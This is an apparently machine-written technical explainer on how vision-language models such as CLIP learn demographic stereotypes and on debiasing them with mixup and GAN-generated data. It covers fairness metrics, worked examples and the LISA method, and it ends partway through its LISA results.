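# Debiasing vision-language models with mixup and GAN-generated training data

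## How vision-language models learn stereotypes, and what changing the data can do

A vision-language model (VLM) learns from images and text together. Some VLMs score how well an image and a sentence match, and others generate text about an image. Most of their training data come from the web, where photographs and captions pair certain occupations and traits with some demographic groups far more often than with others. The models learn these pairings. Debiasing means trying to weaken them, or to narrow the differences in how well a model works for different groups.

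Two debiasing techniques change the training data. Mixup blends pairs of examples into new ones. Generative adversarial networks (GANs) produce artificial images, which can add combinations that the data rarely show, such as men in an occupation that mostly women hold. Researchers developed both techniques mainly on image classifiers, which assign an image a label from a fixed list. Using them on VLMs extends that work, but most of the evidence for them still comes from the simpler models.

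### How CLIP matches images and text

The best-studied VLM of the matching kind is CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained it on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, networks that each turn their input into a vector, or list of numbers. Both vectors have the same number of entries, so the cosine of the angle between them can measure their similarity. CLIP is trained to distinguish the N true pairings in a batch of N pairs from the N² − N false ones. Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768 pairs, so each batch had over a billion false pairings.

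Zhang, Guo and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Joint Vision-Language Social Bias Removal for CLIP*, write out the score that a caption t gives to an image v:

score(t, v) = exp(s(t, v)/τ) / Σ exp(s(t, v′)/τ)

Here s is the similarity of the two vectors, the sum runs over every image v′ in the batch, and τ is a learned scaling factor. Training raises this score for true pairs, along with the corresponding score for matching each image to the captions. This pulls matching vectors together and pushes the rest apart. The objective doesn't distinguish visual features that belong to a caption's meaning from those that merely tend to accompany it.

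CLIP can classify images for tasks it wasn't trained on, which researchers call zero-shot use. The user writes each candidate label into a sentence such as "A photo of a {label}", and CLIP picks the sentence whose vector is closest to the image's. CLIP reached 76.2% accuracy this way on ImageNet, a standard object-recognition benchmark, without using any of the benchmark's 1.28 million labeled training images. Retrieval uses the same comparison to rank many images against one sentence. Because the user's list of labels defines the classifier, a developer can include "criminal" as easily as "dog", and CLIP will score images against either label.

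### How generative VLMs add a language model

VLMs that answer in text usually have three parts: a visual encoder, a language model and a mechanism that joins them (Vo, 2026, *From Pixels to Prompts*). The joining mechanism can be simple. *Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes LLaVA, an early open model that uses a single trainable matrix to convert the output of CLIP's image encoder into the kind of vectors the language model uses for words. Liu, Li and colleagues first trained only the matrix, on 595,000 image-caption pairs, and then trained it together with the language model on 158,000 examples of questions and answers about images. They kept the image encoder's weights frozen throughout, so LLaVA encodes images of people the same way CLIP does.

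Later models keep much of this design. In Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL, the image encoder is first trained on a CLIP-style objective, and then all the parts are trained together, according to *A failure of Imagination* (2026). The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes the same three modules with a newer encoder. Qwen3.5 departs further from this design. *Ovis-Embedding* (2026) describes it as natively trained on interleaved text, images and video.

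A vision-language model's language component brings associations of its own. *Mechanism-Level Evaluation for Vision-Language Models* (2026) traced gender bias inside several generative VLMs by replacing internal activations while the model answered whether a photo showed a man or woman of a given occupation. Vision layers accounted for about 30% of the effect in LLaVA-1.5 and 44–48% in LLaVA-NeXT-7B. In InstructBLIP, they accounted for almost none of it when the prompt named an occupation but dominated when it did not. Better image data can therefore address only part of the bias in such models, and how much depends on the model and the question.

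### From uneven pairs to a learned association

Suppose 80 of every 100 captioned photographs of lawyers show men. Training moves the vector for "lawyer" toward whatever these photographs contain, including suits, bookshelves and the features of male faces. Male facial features help the model find the right image among the tens of thousands in a batch, so training rewards the model for using them. A photograph of a woman then scores lower for "lawyer" than one of a man in the same office, and the model may choose a different label for her.

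*Debiasing CLIP* (2025) found that CLIP recognized male lawyers much more accurately than female ones, but classified legal secretaries of both sexes accurately. Across occupations, the bias was higher where men made up more of the workforce. The paper attributes this to CLIP's training data, but workforce statistics are only a stand-in for what that data contained.

In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) counted how often women and men appear with particular words in LAION-400M, a public collection of 400 million image-text pairs used to train several open CLIP models. They used automatic detectors and classifiers to label the perceived gender of almost 200 million people in the images. For each of more than 2,000 social categories, many of them occupations, they took the images whose captions contained the word and calculated what share of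 the single-gender images showed women. They then measured whether CLIP placed the word closer to images of women or of men. The two measures correlated at 0.75 to 0.84, depending on the test images. Results were similar for Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image generator, and a linear fit from the data's gender ratios predicted 60–70% of the gender bias in both kinds of model.

This is the best available evidence that co-occurrence matters, and the main justification for data-based debiasing. But it is a correlation. Girrbach and colleagues did not retrain a model on rebalanced data, so the figure does not show how much bias rebalancing would remove. They suggest that the remainder comes from indirect co-occurrences between words or from amplification during training. Their equivalent test for race was inconclusive because too few of the concepts appeared with non-white people often enough to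 measure.

### Scarcity, correlation and wording

"Biased data" can mean several problems that need different fixes. The simplest is having too few examples of some groups. Among the people Girrbach and colleagues detected in LAION-400M, a classifier labeled about 28% as White, roughly four times the share labeled Black, the next largest group. For more than half, it found no clear cue. A model trained on few examples of a group may perform poorly on that group whatever the task.

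Group and label can be correlated even when no group is scarce. A dataset could hold equal numbers of men and women and still show men in 80% of its lawyer photographs and women in 80% of its nurse photographs. Girrbach and colleagues looked for such correlations by comparing each group's share of images with crime-related captions to its share of the whole dataset. In the crime-related images, men were overrepresented by 57%, Black people by 51% and Middle Eastern people by 206%, while White people were underrepresented by 22%. Middle Eastern people are also scarce in the data, but collecting more images of them from the same web sources would probably bring in the same captions. Breaking a correlation requires images of particular combinations of group and label.

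Captions can also carry stereotypes. *Survey of Social Bias in Vision-Language Models* (Lee, Bang and colleagues, 2023) describes several ways in which human annotators introduce them into popular captioning datasets. Annotators mention gender more often when it clashes with a traditional role, as in "female surgeon". If they call male surgeons just "surgeon", that word will mostly accompany pictures of men, even when the photographs are balanced by gender. Annotators also guess at things the image does not show, such as a person's occupation or relationship to someone else. Sometimes they mistake a person's gender in a way that fits a stereotype. For example, two of five captions for a photograph of a woman carrying a surfboard call her a man. Adding images does not correct such captions. Most of these problems don't arise for a classifier trained on fixed labels, which is one reason why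 debiasing that works on classifiers may not work on VLMs.

### Group gaps and stereotyped associations

Bias can be measured as group gaps or as stereotyped associations. A group gap is a difference between demographic groups in a model's accuracy, error rate or rate of positive predictions. Formal fairness criteria such as demographic parity are defined in terms of these gaps. A stereotyped association is a link between a group and a trait or role that the input does not support. Such an association will often show up as a gap if someone tests the right label, but a model can also have either one without the other.

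Radford and colleagues, who built CLIP, tested it on FairFace, a set of face photographs balanced by race, gender and age. Zero-shot CLIP identified gender with more than 95% accuracy in every racial group, so an audit of that task would have found almost no gap. The researchers then added labels that no face photograph could support, such as "thief", "criminal" and "gorilla". CLIP assigned crime-related labels to 16.5% of the male images and 9.8% of the female ones. It assigned non-human labels to about 14% of the images of Black people, against under 8% for every other group.

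The size of the effect depended heavily on the label list. When the researchers added the label "child", the share of 3-to-9-year-olds who received a crime-related or non-human label fell from 35.0% to 4.3%, with the model and its training data unchanged. Comparisons of a model before and after augmentation therefore have to use the same labels.

Stereotyped associations can also appear only among the labels a model considers less probable. On photographs of members of the US Congress, CLIP got everyone's gender right, and its most probable labels for both sexes included "lawmaker" and "legislator". When Radford and colleagues lowered the probability threshold for labels from 4% to 0.5%, "nanny" and "housekeeper" appeared for women and "prisoner" and "mobster" for men.

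The same problem is easier to see in generative VLMs. *How Reasoning Influences Intersectional Biases in Vision Language Models* (2025) asked five of them to choose an occupation from a list for a photograph of a face, and their choices were skewed by race and gender. LLaVA-1.5-13B cited dreadlocks and an open mouth as reasons for choosing "musician". The question has no correct answer based on a face alone, so accuracy is not a useful measure here.

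A model can also make more errors for one group without linking that group to any trait or role. Lee and colleagues cite a well-known audit of commercial gender classifiers, in which the error rate was about 34.7% for darker-skinned women and at most 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. Training on more photographs of darker-skinned women might well narrow that gap, but there is no particular reason to expect it to change how a model links women to housekeeping. A debiasing result therefore means little unless one knows whether it measured error rates or stereotyped associations.

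### Mixup and GANs in outline

The usual way to train a classifier is to minimize its average error on the training examples, a rule known as empirical risk minimization (ERM). ERM checks the model only at those examples and leaves its behavior between them open. Zhang, Cisse and colleagues (2017), in *mixup*, proposed to train on points in between. From two random examples with inputs x₁ and x₂ and labels y₁ and y₂, they form a new one:

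x̃ = λx₁ + (1 − λ)x₂

ỹ = λy₁ + (1 − λ)y₂

The weight λ lies between 0 and 1. If the task is to detect smiling and λ is 0.7, a smiling face (label 1) and an unsmiling one (label 0) combine into an image like a double exposure, with the label 0.7. Each blend uses a new λ drawn from a Beta(α, α) distribution. Small values of α keep most blends close to one of the two originals, and as α approaches zero the method becomes ERM. Training on the blends pushes the model to change its predictions gradually from one example to the other. On CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small object photographs, this cut one image classifier's test error from 5.6% to 4.2%. Zhang and colleagues aimed to improve general accuracy and robustness, and they tested the method on images, speech and tabular data. Later work applied it to bias, using blends that range from one demographic group to another.

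GANs go back to Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*. A GAN consists of two networks in competition. The generator G takes a latent vector z, a list of random numbers, and produces an image G(z). The discriminator D looks at an image and estimates the probability that it is real. *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) compares them to a counterfeiter and the police. Both networks train on one quantity, which *Conditional Generative Adversarial Nets* (2014) writes as:

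V(D, G) = E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

E is an average over real images x in the first term and over latent vectors in the second. Training the discriminator increases V by moving its probabilities toward 1 for real images and toward 0 for generated ones. Training the generator decreases V by producing images that the discriminator classifies as real. In theory, training ends when the generator reproduces the distribution of the training data and the discriminator's best output is ½ for every image.

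A GAN that copied the lawyer photographs perfectly would also make 80% of its lawyers men. To reduce this bias, researchers have to steer the GAN toward rare combinations, such as female lawyers, through its training data or the choice of latent vectors.

### Where each method intervenes

Lee and colleagues sort debiasing methods by the stage at which they act. Pre-processing changes the data before training. In-processing changes the training, usually through the objective or a constraint on it. Post-processing adjusts a finished model or its outputs, which helps when only the developer can retrain the model.

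The survey classifies GAN augmentation as pre-processing because the generated images are added to the dataset before ordinary training begins. The same images can therefore be used to train any number of models. The survey classifies fair mixup, a method by Ching-Yao Chuang and Youssef Mroueh, as in-processing because it changes the training objective and leaves the dataset as it was. Fair mixup blends examples from different demographic groups and adds a penalty when the model's average prediction changes as the blend shifts from one group to the other. Plain mixup falls somewhere in between, since Zhang and colleagues call it data augmentation but create new blends during training.

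Both of these entries come from the survey's chapter on vision-only models. Its list of mitigation methods for vision-language models includes no pre-processing methods. The closest is a sampling scheme that draws men and women equally often for gender-neutral search queries, which the survey classifies as in-processing. Pre-processing methods may be missing partly because changing the original data means training again, and Radford and colleagues needed 12 days on 256 graphics processors to train their largest transformer-based CLIP model. Lee and colleagues also note that photographs allow no edit as simple as replacing "woman" with "man" in a sentence, which changes the gender and little else. In a photograph, the background may influence the prediction more than the person's gender does.

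Debiasing a VLM also involves both images and text. Zhang, Guo and Kankanhalli found different social biases in CLIP's image and text vectors. The image vectors linked men with careers and women with family, while the significant biases in the text vectors concerned race and the association of gender with science. Earlier methods that removed bias from only the image or text vectors had damaged CLIP's ability to match images with text. Those methods edited the vectors of a model that was already trained, so the finding suggests a risk for data augmentation but doesn't test it directly. The risk is still relevant because every image that a GAN adds to a VLM's training data needs a caption, and mixup's formula, which averages numerical labels, doesn't specify how to average two sentences.

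## Measuring the imbalance before adding data

Before adding images, a developer needs to know which combinations of group and label have too few, and how many more each needs. An invented dataset of 1,000 photographs, each of one person, can illustrate the calculation. Of these, 400 show doctors (320 men and 80 women) and 600 show people in other occupations (240 men and 360 women). The target label is "doctor" and the protected attribute is gender, simplified for now to two groups.

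### Counting what the dataset holds

Skew is the share of a target label's positive examples that belongs to the larger group. Ramaswamy, Kim and Russakovsky (2020), in *Fair Attribute Classification through Latent Space De-biasing*, calculate it as:

skew = max(N₁, N₂) / (N₁ + N₂)

N₁ and N₂ are the numbers of positive examples in the two groups. For the doctors, skew is 320/400, or 0.8. Equal numbers would give 0.5, and a label that only one group ever has would give 1. Skew is worth measuring early because it may affect how well GAN images work. Ramaswamy and colleagues used them to train face-attribute classifiers. Compared with another method, theirs left slightly smaller gender gaps for labels with skew below 0.7, but clearly larger gaps for labels above it. "Doctor" falls in the higher range.

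Skew leaves out the people who lack the label. In the example, 57% of the men are doctors (320 of 560) and 18% of the women are (80 of 440). As long as those shares differ, gender helps predict the label. Adding 240 female doctors lowers skew to 0.5 but doesn't equalize the shares, because women still make up most of the non-doctors. Equalizing them takes another 120 photographs of men in other occupations.

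| Dataset | Male doctors | Female doctors | Other men | Other women | Skew | Men who are doctors | Women who are doctors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 320 | 80 | 240 | 360 | 0.8 | 57% | 18% |
| Plus 240 female doctors | 320 | 320 | 240 | 360 | 0.5 | 57% | 47% |
| Plus 120 other men | 320 | 320 | 360 | 360 | 0.5 | 47% | 47% |

In general, gender carries no information about the label when male doctors × other women equals female doctors × other men. Several additions satisfy this rule. Adding only female doctors would take 400 of them and result in a skew of 0.6 toward women. Deleting 240 male doctors and 120 other women also works without artificial images, but it leaves only 640 photographs, with 80 doctors of each gender.

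Skew can even indicate the wrong direction of bias when one group dominates the whole dataset. *Directional Bias Amplification* (Wang and Russakovsky, 2021) gives an example from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with about 2.5 times as many men as women. Ovens in COCO are associated with women, even though men appear in 56% of the images with ovens. Men and ovens appear together in 1.03% of all images, less than the 1.29% expected by chance. A developer who relied on skew would add more images of women with ovens and strengthen the stereotype.

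Image-caption data have no target labels, so a word in the caption, such as "doctor", has to stand in for the label. Girrbach and colleagues counted only single-gender images in LAION-400M because a caption describes the whole picture and may not indicate which person is the doctor. They also dropped words that appeared fewer than 100 times. The non-doctor counts are the weak point of this approach, since a picture can show a doctor even if its caption doesn't include the word.

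### Gaps in a model's predictions

The remaining measures apply to a trained model. Suppose an image classifier learns from the original 1,000 photographs and then labels 1,000 new ones with the same composition:

| Cell | Photographs | Labeled "doctor" | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Male doctors | 320 | 288 | 90% |
| Female doctors | 80 | 48 | 60% |
| Other men | 240 | 48 | 80% |
| Other women | 360 | 18 | 95% |

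In the formulas below, Y is the true label, Ŷ the prediction and A the group.

**Demographic parity gap** = |P(Ŷ=1 | A=men) − P(Ŷ=1 | A=women)|

The classifier labels 336 of 560 men (60%) and 66 of 440 women (15%) as doctors, a gap of 45 percentage points. For attributes with more than two groups, *Evaluating the Fairness of Discriminative Foundation Models in Computer Vision* (Ali, Kleindessner and colleagues, 2023) uses the largest gap between any two groups.

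**Equalized odds gap** = the larger of |TPR(men) − TPR(women)| and |FPR(men) − FPR(women)|

The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of actual doctors that the classifier labels as doctors, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-doctors that it labels as doctors. The TPRs are 90% and 60%, a difference of 30 points, and the FPRs are 20% and 5%, a difference of 15 points. The gap is the larger difference, 30 points. Some researchers average the two differences or report them separately, so published figures aren't always comparable.

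**Difference in equality of opportunity (DEO)** = |FNR(men) − FNR(women)|

The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of actual doctors that the classifier misses, or 1 − TPR. The classifier misses 10% of male doctors and 40% of female doctors, so DEO, the difference between the two FNRs, is 30 points. DEO always equals the difference in TPR and doesn't account for false positives.

**Worst-group accuracy** = the lowest accuracy in any cell

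Here a cell is a combination of group and label, and accuracy is lowest for female doctors, at 60%. Dividing the photographs by gender alone would hide this, because accuracy is 86% for men and 89% for women. The figure for women is high because the classifier does so well on the many women who aren't doctors. Overall accuracy, at 87%, hides the problem too. Researchers also use worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy in the lowest-scoring cell, to choose between models.

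The most important figure here, the accuracy on female doctors, rests on only 80 photographs. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 49% to 71%, so a debiasing method that raised it to 66% might have achieved nothing. Retraining the same model with a different random seed adds further variation. Wang and Russakovsky trained three kinds of face-attribute classifier five times each. The classifiers' ranking by average precision, a measure of accuracy, was consistent, but the intervals for their fairness measures overlapped too much to tell which was fairest. They also found that 25 of 48 recent fairness papers reported a fairness result without error bars.

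### Why parity and equal error rates can conflict

In the example, the base rate, or the share of a group that truly has the label, differs between the two genders. A perfect classifier would have an equalized odds gap of zero, but its demographic parity gap would be 39 points because it would reproduce those base rates.

The conflict isn't limited to perfect classifiers. Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026), in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, start from the share q of a group that receives a positive prediction. If p is the group's base rate, then:

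q = p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR

Under equalized odds, both groups have the same TPR and FPR. Subtracting one group's equation from the other's gives:

q(men) − q(women) = (p(men) − p(women)) × (TPR − FPR)

Demographic parity requires the left side to be zero, which happens only if the base rates are equal or TPR equals FPR. If TPR equals FPR, the classifier labels non-doctors as doctors at the same rate as it labels actual doctors as doctors. A doctor classifier with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 10% for both genders would have a parity gap of 31 percentage points.

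Bargh and colleagues illustrate the drawback with an invented bank that preselects mortgage applicants. A third of the experienced workers and a tenth of the young ones would repay on time. Choosing 30% of each group without regard to repayment satisfies both criteria but is no better than a lottery. A more useful classifier could find 70% of the applicants in each group who would repay on time and still choose 30% of each group. But it would then have to approve 26% of the young applicants who wouldn't repay on time, compared with 10% of the experienced ones.

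Adding the 360 photographs makes both base rates in the training set 47%, which removes the conflict there, but it doesn't change the base rates where the model is used. The same classifier can therefore have no parity gap on a balanced test set and a 31-point gap on one with the original proportions. Comparisons before and after augmentation need to use the same, unchanged test set.

The criterion depends on whether the label has a right answer. In their tests of CLIP, Ali and colleagues compare true positive rates for labels on which people from different backgrounds would agree, such as wearing glasses. They use demographic parity for choices like "criminal" or "innocent person", and for "doctor" or "nurse" when the dataset doesn't record anyone's profession. Most tests for stereotyped associations in VLMs also use labels with no right answer.

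### Bias amplification

A model may exaggerate an imbalance in its training data as well as reproduce it. The usual measure of this amplification, which Zhao and colleagues introduced in 2017, compares the larger group's share of the predicted positives with its share of the true ones. Men make up 80% of the true doctors and 83.6% of the predicted ones (336 of 402), so the amplification is 3.6 percentage points.

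Because this measure starts from the group with the larger share, it makes the same mistake as skew. In COCO it classed ovens as male. The model then predicted ovens too rarely with men, which strengthened the link to women, and the measure recorded this as a reduction in bias. Wang and Russakovsky proposed a directional version. For bias that runs from the group to the label, it is:

BiasAmp = average of ±[P(Ŷ=1 | A=a) − P(Y=1 | A=a)]

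The average covers all groups and labels. The sign is plus where group and label occur together more often than they would by chance, and minus otherwise. In the example, the rate for men rises from 57.1% to 60%, and the rate for women falls from 18.2% to 15%. Both changes strengthen the existing correlation, so both count as positive, and their average gives an amplification of 3.0 points.

A second version measures bias from the label to the group, which arises when a model predicts gender from the surroundings. The direction of the bias affects the remedy. For one COCO model, the male share of images with keyboards was 70% in the data and 83% in the predictions. The increase occurred because the model predicted "man" too often in images with keyboards, even though it detected too few keyboards in images of men. A developer can prevent this error by not predicting gender at all. *Evaluating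 Bias and Fairness in Gender-Neutral Pretrained Vision-and-Language Models* extends the directional measure to VLMs, using nouns from the captions as labels and adding a neutral category to male and female.

In that 2023 paper, as in Wang and Russakovsky's, a negative score means the predictions are less biased than the training data, and a score of zero means only that they are equally biased. Wang and Russakovsky found almost no amplification in COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, although its false positive rates differed widely between two racial groups. The measure is also sensitive to the threshold, the score above which a model gives a positive answer. Zhao and colleagues' COCO model predicted "man" for 75.6% of images when the true figure was 71.2%. Moving the threshold to match the true figure cut amplification on their measure from 0.040 to 0.001, while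 their own debiasing method had cut it only to 0.021. Ramaswamy and colleagues avoid this problem by setting each classifier's threshold so that it makes as many positive predictions as there are actual positives.

### MaxSkew for image retrieval

When CLIP ranks images against a sentence, there may be no true labels to compare with, and the concern is who appears near the top. MaxSkew comes from *Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems* (2019), which applied it to LinkedIn's search for job candidates. Despite the name, it is a different quantity from the skew of a dataset:

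MaxSkew@k = max over groups a of ln(fₐ / dₐ)

Here fₐ is the group's share of the top k results and dₐ is its desired share. If 80 of the top 100 results show men and the desired share is half, MaxSkew@100 is ln(0.8/0.5) = 0.47. A perfectly balanced list scores 0. With two groups and a desired share of half for each, the maximum is ln 2, or 0.69.

Variants of the formula give very different numbers for the same list. Ali and colleagues take the absolute value of each logarithm, so the shortage of women counts for more than the surplus of men. The list then scores |ln(0.2/0.5)| = 0.92. *Bias Is a Subspace, Not a Coordinate* (2025) also uses absolute values but compares each group's share of the list with its share of the dataset. Women make up 44% of the example dataset, so the score would be |ln(0.2/0.44)| = 0.79.

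The choice of desired share is a value judgment. A search for "doctor" that returned 100 random doctors from the example dataset would contain about 80 men and score 0.47, even though every result was a doctor. Researchers therefore usually choose queries that don't justify any difference, such as "a clever person", and average the scores over many of them, as *From Global to Local* (2025) does for CLIP. Ali and colleagues point out that averaging the signed surplus of men would be a mistake, because a mostly female list for "home-maker" could cancel a mostly male one for "technician". MaxSkew scores can't cancel in this way because they are never negative.

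MaxSkew also ignores order within the top k, so a list with all its women at the bottom scores the same as one with the same number of women spread throughout. *Selective Test-Time Debiasing for CLIP via Reward Gating* (2026) reports it alongside NDKL, a measure of how far the mix of groups diverges from an even one. Neither metric isolates the effect of gender. *Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks* (2025) found that slightly blurring the backgrounds of photographs changed CLIP's results drastically. In one example, only one image appeared in the results both before and after blurring. If augmentation changes the typical background as well as the gender balance, a lower MaxSkew could come from either change.

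### What the group labels record

All of these measures require assigning each person to a group, and the people photographed rarely choose their own. Dehdashtian, He and colleagues note in *Fairness and Bias Mitigation in Computer Vision* (2024) that most demographic labels in vision datasets record what an annotator perceived. CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs that many GAN studies use, has a label called "Male". Ramaswamy and colleagues could not tell whether it meant sex assigned at birth, gender identity or gender expression. They assumed it meant perceived gender because a labeling company had supplied it. Some of CelebA's target labels, such as "Young", also seem to depend on perceived gender.

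Perceived gender is reasonable for testing how a model responds to appearance, which is all the model receives, but it is a poor basis for claims about how well a system works for people who identify as women, because annotators will have put some of them in the wrong group. Binary coding leaves non-binary people out or assigns them to a group they don't belong to. Lee and colleagues cite a scheme that works only if people describe themselves, with six options: cis man, cis woman, transgender man, transgender woman, non-binary and none of these.

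Lee and colleagues found lists of two to seven racial categories in vision research. Some researchers label skin tone instead. The Fitzpatrick scale, designed to estimate how skin reacts to ultraviolet light, has six levels and works less well for darker skin. Some researchers reduce it to "lighter" and "darker". The Monk scale has ten levels, spread more evenly. Skin tone is easier to define than race and suits tests of whether a model fails on darker faces, but it is less suitable for studying stereotypes. For example, the excess of crime-related captions for Middle Eastern people in LAION-400M would be hard to find in data sorted only by skin tone.

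Web-scale datasets show too many people to label by hand, so a model has to do it. Girrbach and colleagues trained classifiers on images where several generative VLMs had agreed on the label, then checked 648 results against two human annotators. For race and ethnicity, Cohen's kappa between classifier and human was 0.638, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The two humans reached only 0.654 with each other, so a better classifier could hardly have scored higher. Gender was easier. The classifier never confused men with women in this sample, but it sometimes inferred gender from clothing when most of the person was hidden.

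Even a low rate of labeling error can badly distort the smallest groups. Suppose a gender classifier mislabels 5% of each gender in a set of 320 male and 80 female doctors. It labels 16 men as women and 4 women as men, so 92 doctors appear to be women, of whom 17% are men. Measured skew falls from 0.8 to 0.77, and the apparent shortage of women falls from 240 to 216. Ali and colleagues used CLIP to infer group labels for training some of their debiasing methods, but always evaluated the results with the dataset's own labels. Evaluating this way is a sensible minimum, especially when the labeling model is also the one being tested.

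### How the number of cells grows

Balancing gender alone can leave large gaps between, say, Black women and White women. Checking for them means counting every combination, and the number of cells is the number of target labels times the number of categories in each attribute. With two target labels, "doctor" and "other", the 1,000 photographs soon run out:

| Attributes | Cells | Average photographs per cell |
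|---|---|---|
| Gender (2) | 4 | 250 |
| Gender and race (7) | 28 | 36 |
| Gender, race and age (4 bands) | 112 | 9 |
| Gender, race, age and skin tone (6) | 672 | 1.5 |

With 50 occupations instead of two labels, gender, race and age alone would produce 2,800 cells. Real cells are also uneven, so some would contain fewer examples than the average. The 80 female doctors would average fewer than three per combination of race and age. *Bias in Pruned Vision Models* (2023), a study of image classifiers, doesn't calculate bias amplification when a combination occurs fewer than about ten times in the test data. Even the average cell in the third row would fall below that threshold.

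Small cells also distort worst-group accuracy. If a classifier is truly 85% accurate in each of 28 cells and is tested on ten photographs from each, there is about a 76% chance that at least one cell will score 60% or lower. Multicalibration requires accurate predicted probabilities across many overlapping groups, so it is limited by the same shortage of data. A developer can merge categories or choose a few important intersections in advance, but may miss problems in the others.

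If the dataset is counted by gender but not by combinations of gender and race, generated images can balance gender while repeating a racial imbalance. If 72 of the 80 female doctors are White, adding 240 generated ones in the same proportions would bring the total to 320, of whom only 32 are not White, even though the gender skew would be 0.5, which is perfectly balanced.

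## Blending examples from different groups with mixup

Mixup makes new training examples by blending existing ones, so a developer can use it when, for example, a dataset has too few photographs of female doctors and they can't collect more. Whether it reduces bias depends mainly on which examples the developer blends. The tests described below used image, text or tabular models, not VLMs.

### The procedure

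The basic version, with random pairs, has five steps:

1. Take a batch of training images, the set that the model processes before each update of its weights.
2. Shuffle a copy of the batch and line it up with the original, so that every image has a random partner.
3. Draw a weight λ from a Beta(α, α) distribution.
4. Blend each image with its partner pixel by pixel, giving the image weight λ and the partner 1 − λ. Blend their labels with the same weights.
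5. Calculate the loss on the blends and update the model.

With cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, the loss for a blended label is λ times the loss for the first label plus 1 − λ times the loss for the second. Each pass through the data uses new partners and weights, so there are no extra images to store. Zhang and colleagues found that blending one batch with a shuffled copy of itself worked as well as blending two separate batches. They also found that blending three or more images at once took more computation and brought no further gain.

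### Which pairs to blend

Random pairing does not change the average correlation between group and label. In the example dataset of 1,000 photographs, the correlation between being male and being a doctor is 0.39, and it stays at 0.39 on average after random mixup because mixup blends gender and label in the same proportions. For example, a blend of 70% male doctor and 30% female non-doctor is 70% male and 70% "doctor". To weaken the correlation, a developer has to choose which photographs to pair.

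| Pair | Share of random pairs | Gender in the blend | Label in the blend | Expected effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Male doctor, female doctor | 5% | Varies with λ | Always "doctor" | Discourages using gender as a sign of occupation |
| Female doctor, other woman | 6% | Always female | Varies with λ | Encourages using features other than gender |
| Male doctor, other woman | 23% | Varies with λ | Rises with the male share | Reinforces the correlation |
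| Female doctor, other man | 4% | Varies with λ | Rises with the female share | Counters the correlation |

Most debiasing methods use the first two kinds of pair. Zhang and colleagues found that blending only images with the same label did not produce mixup's usual gains in accuracy, but they weren't trying to break a correlation. *SelecMix* blends pairs that contradict the bias in the training data, and presents this as an alternative to generative models, which can be hard to train.

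Some evidence also suggests that crossing groups matters more than blending itself. *Selective Mixup for Debiasing Question Selection in Computerized Adaptive Testing* (2025) compared blends within one test-taker's answers, between similar test-takers in the same group, and between test-takers in different groups. The cross-group blends consistently did best. However, the data were records of exam answers, and the model's task was to choose the next question.

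### What to blend, and in what proportions

Blending pixels produces an image that looks like a double exposure. CutMix, a variant, pastes a rectangle from one image into the other, which keeps both parts sharp but can cover a face or miss it. Mixup can also run both images through part of the network and blend the resulting internal features. The early layers then process ordinary photographs, and the blending affects the later layers, where a network is more likely to represent things like hair length or a white coat. Text has no pixels to average, so mixup for language models usually blends internal features too. A further extension blends the image and text vectors of a VLM.

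The parameter α controls how thoroughly the examples mix. With α = 0.2, about two thirds of blends are at least 90% one image. That share falls to 20% with α = 1, where every weight is equally likely, and to 6% with α = 2. A small α therefore leaves most cross-group blends looking much like one group or the other, with fewer examples in between.

The best value of α depends on the data. On ImageNet, Zhang and colleagues got improvements with α between 0.1 and 0.4, while large values made the model underfit, or fail to learn even the training data well. They used α = 1 on CIFAR-10. Larger values can help when many labels are wrong: when they replaced half of CIFAR-10's training labels with random ones, α = 32 cut the final test error from 44.6% to 12.7%. *SelectMix* (2025), which proposes a method for choosing pairs when labels are unreliable, tested five values on versions of CIFAR-10 with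 human labeling errors. On the version with the most errors, final accuracy was 78.1% at α = 0.1, 90.2% at α = 1 and 88.6% at α = 4. These experiments measured overall accuracy, so a developer who wants to reduce a gap between groups still has to choose α by checking that gap on validation data.

### LISA

The best-known method for selecting pairs is LISA, which Yao, Wang and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Improving Out-of-Distribution Robustness via Selective Augmentation*. They use "domain" for any attribute that may be wrongly associated with the label, such as the background of a photograph or a demographic group. LISA works as follows:

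1. Draw λ from a Beta distribution and take a batch of examples.
2. With probability p, apply the same-label rule to the whole batch. Otherwise apply the same-domain rule.
3. Under the same-label rule, give each example a random partner with the same label and a different domain. Under the same-domain rule, give it a partner with the same domain and a different label.
4. Blend the pairs and their labels, and update the model on the blends alone.

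The partners come from the whole training set, so a batch with few female doctors doesn't limit the choice. Yao and colleagues chose p by validation, using 0.5 on three datasets with two domains each and 1 on CivilComments, which has eight. They suggest using the same-label rule more when there are many domains, and the same-domain rule when domain and label are strongly correlated.

They tested LISA on four datasets where some combinations of domain and label are rare. Colored MNIST contains handwritten digits whose color matches their class in 80% of the training images. Waterbirds shows water birds and land birds, mostly against matching backgrounds. In the CelebA task, hair color is correlated with gender. CivilComments contains online comments that mention demographic identities, each labeled toxic or not. They used ResNet-50 classifiers for images and DistilBERT for text. The table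 gives worst-group accuracy in percent, averaged over three runs. Upweighting means multiplying the loss on examples from small groups so that they count for more.

| Training method | Colored MNIST | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM baseline | 0.0 | 63.7 | 47.8 | 56.0 |
| Random mixup | 3.1 | 56.2 | 46.4 | 67.2 |
| Upweighting | 66.0 | 88.0 | 83.3 | 69.2 |
| Random mixup and upweighting | 71.8 | 85.6 | 88.0 | 66.1 |
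| LISA | 73.3 | 89.2 | 89.3 | 72.6 |

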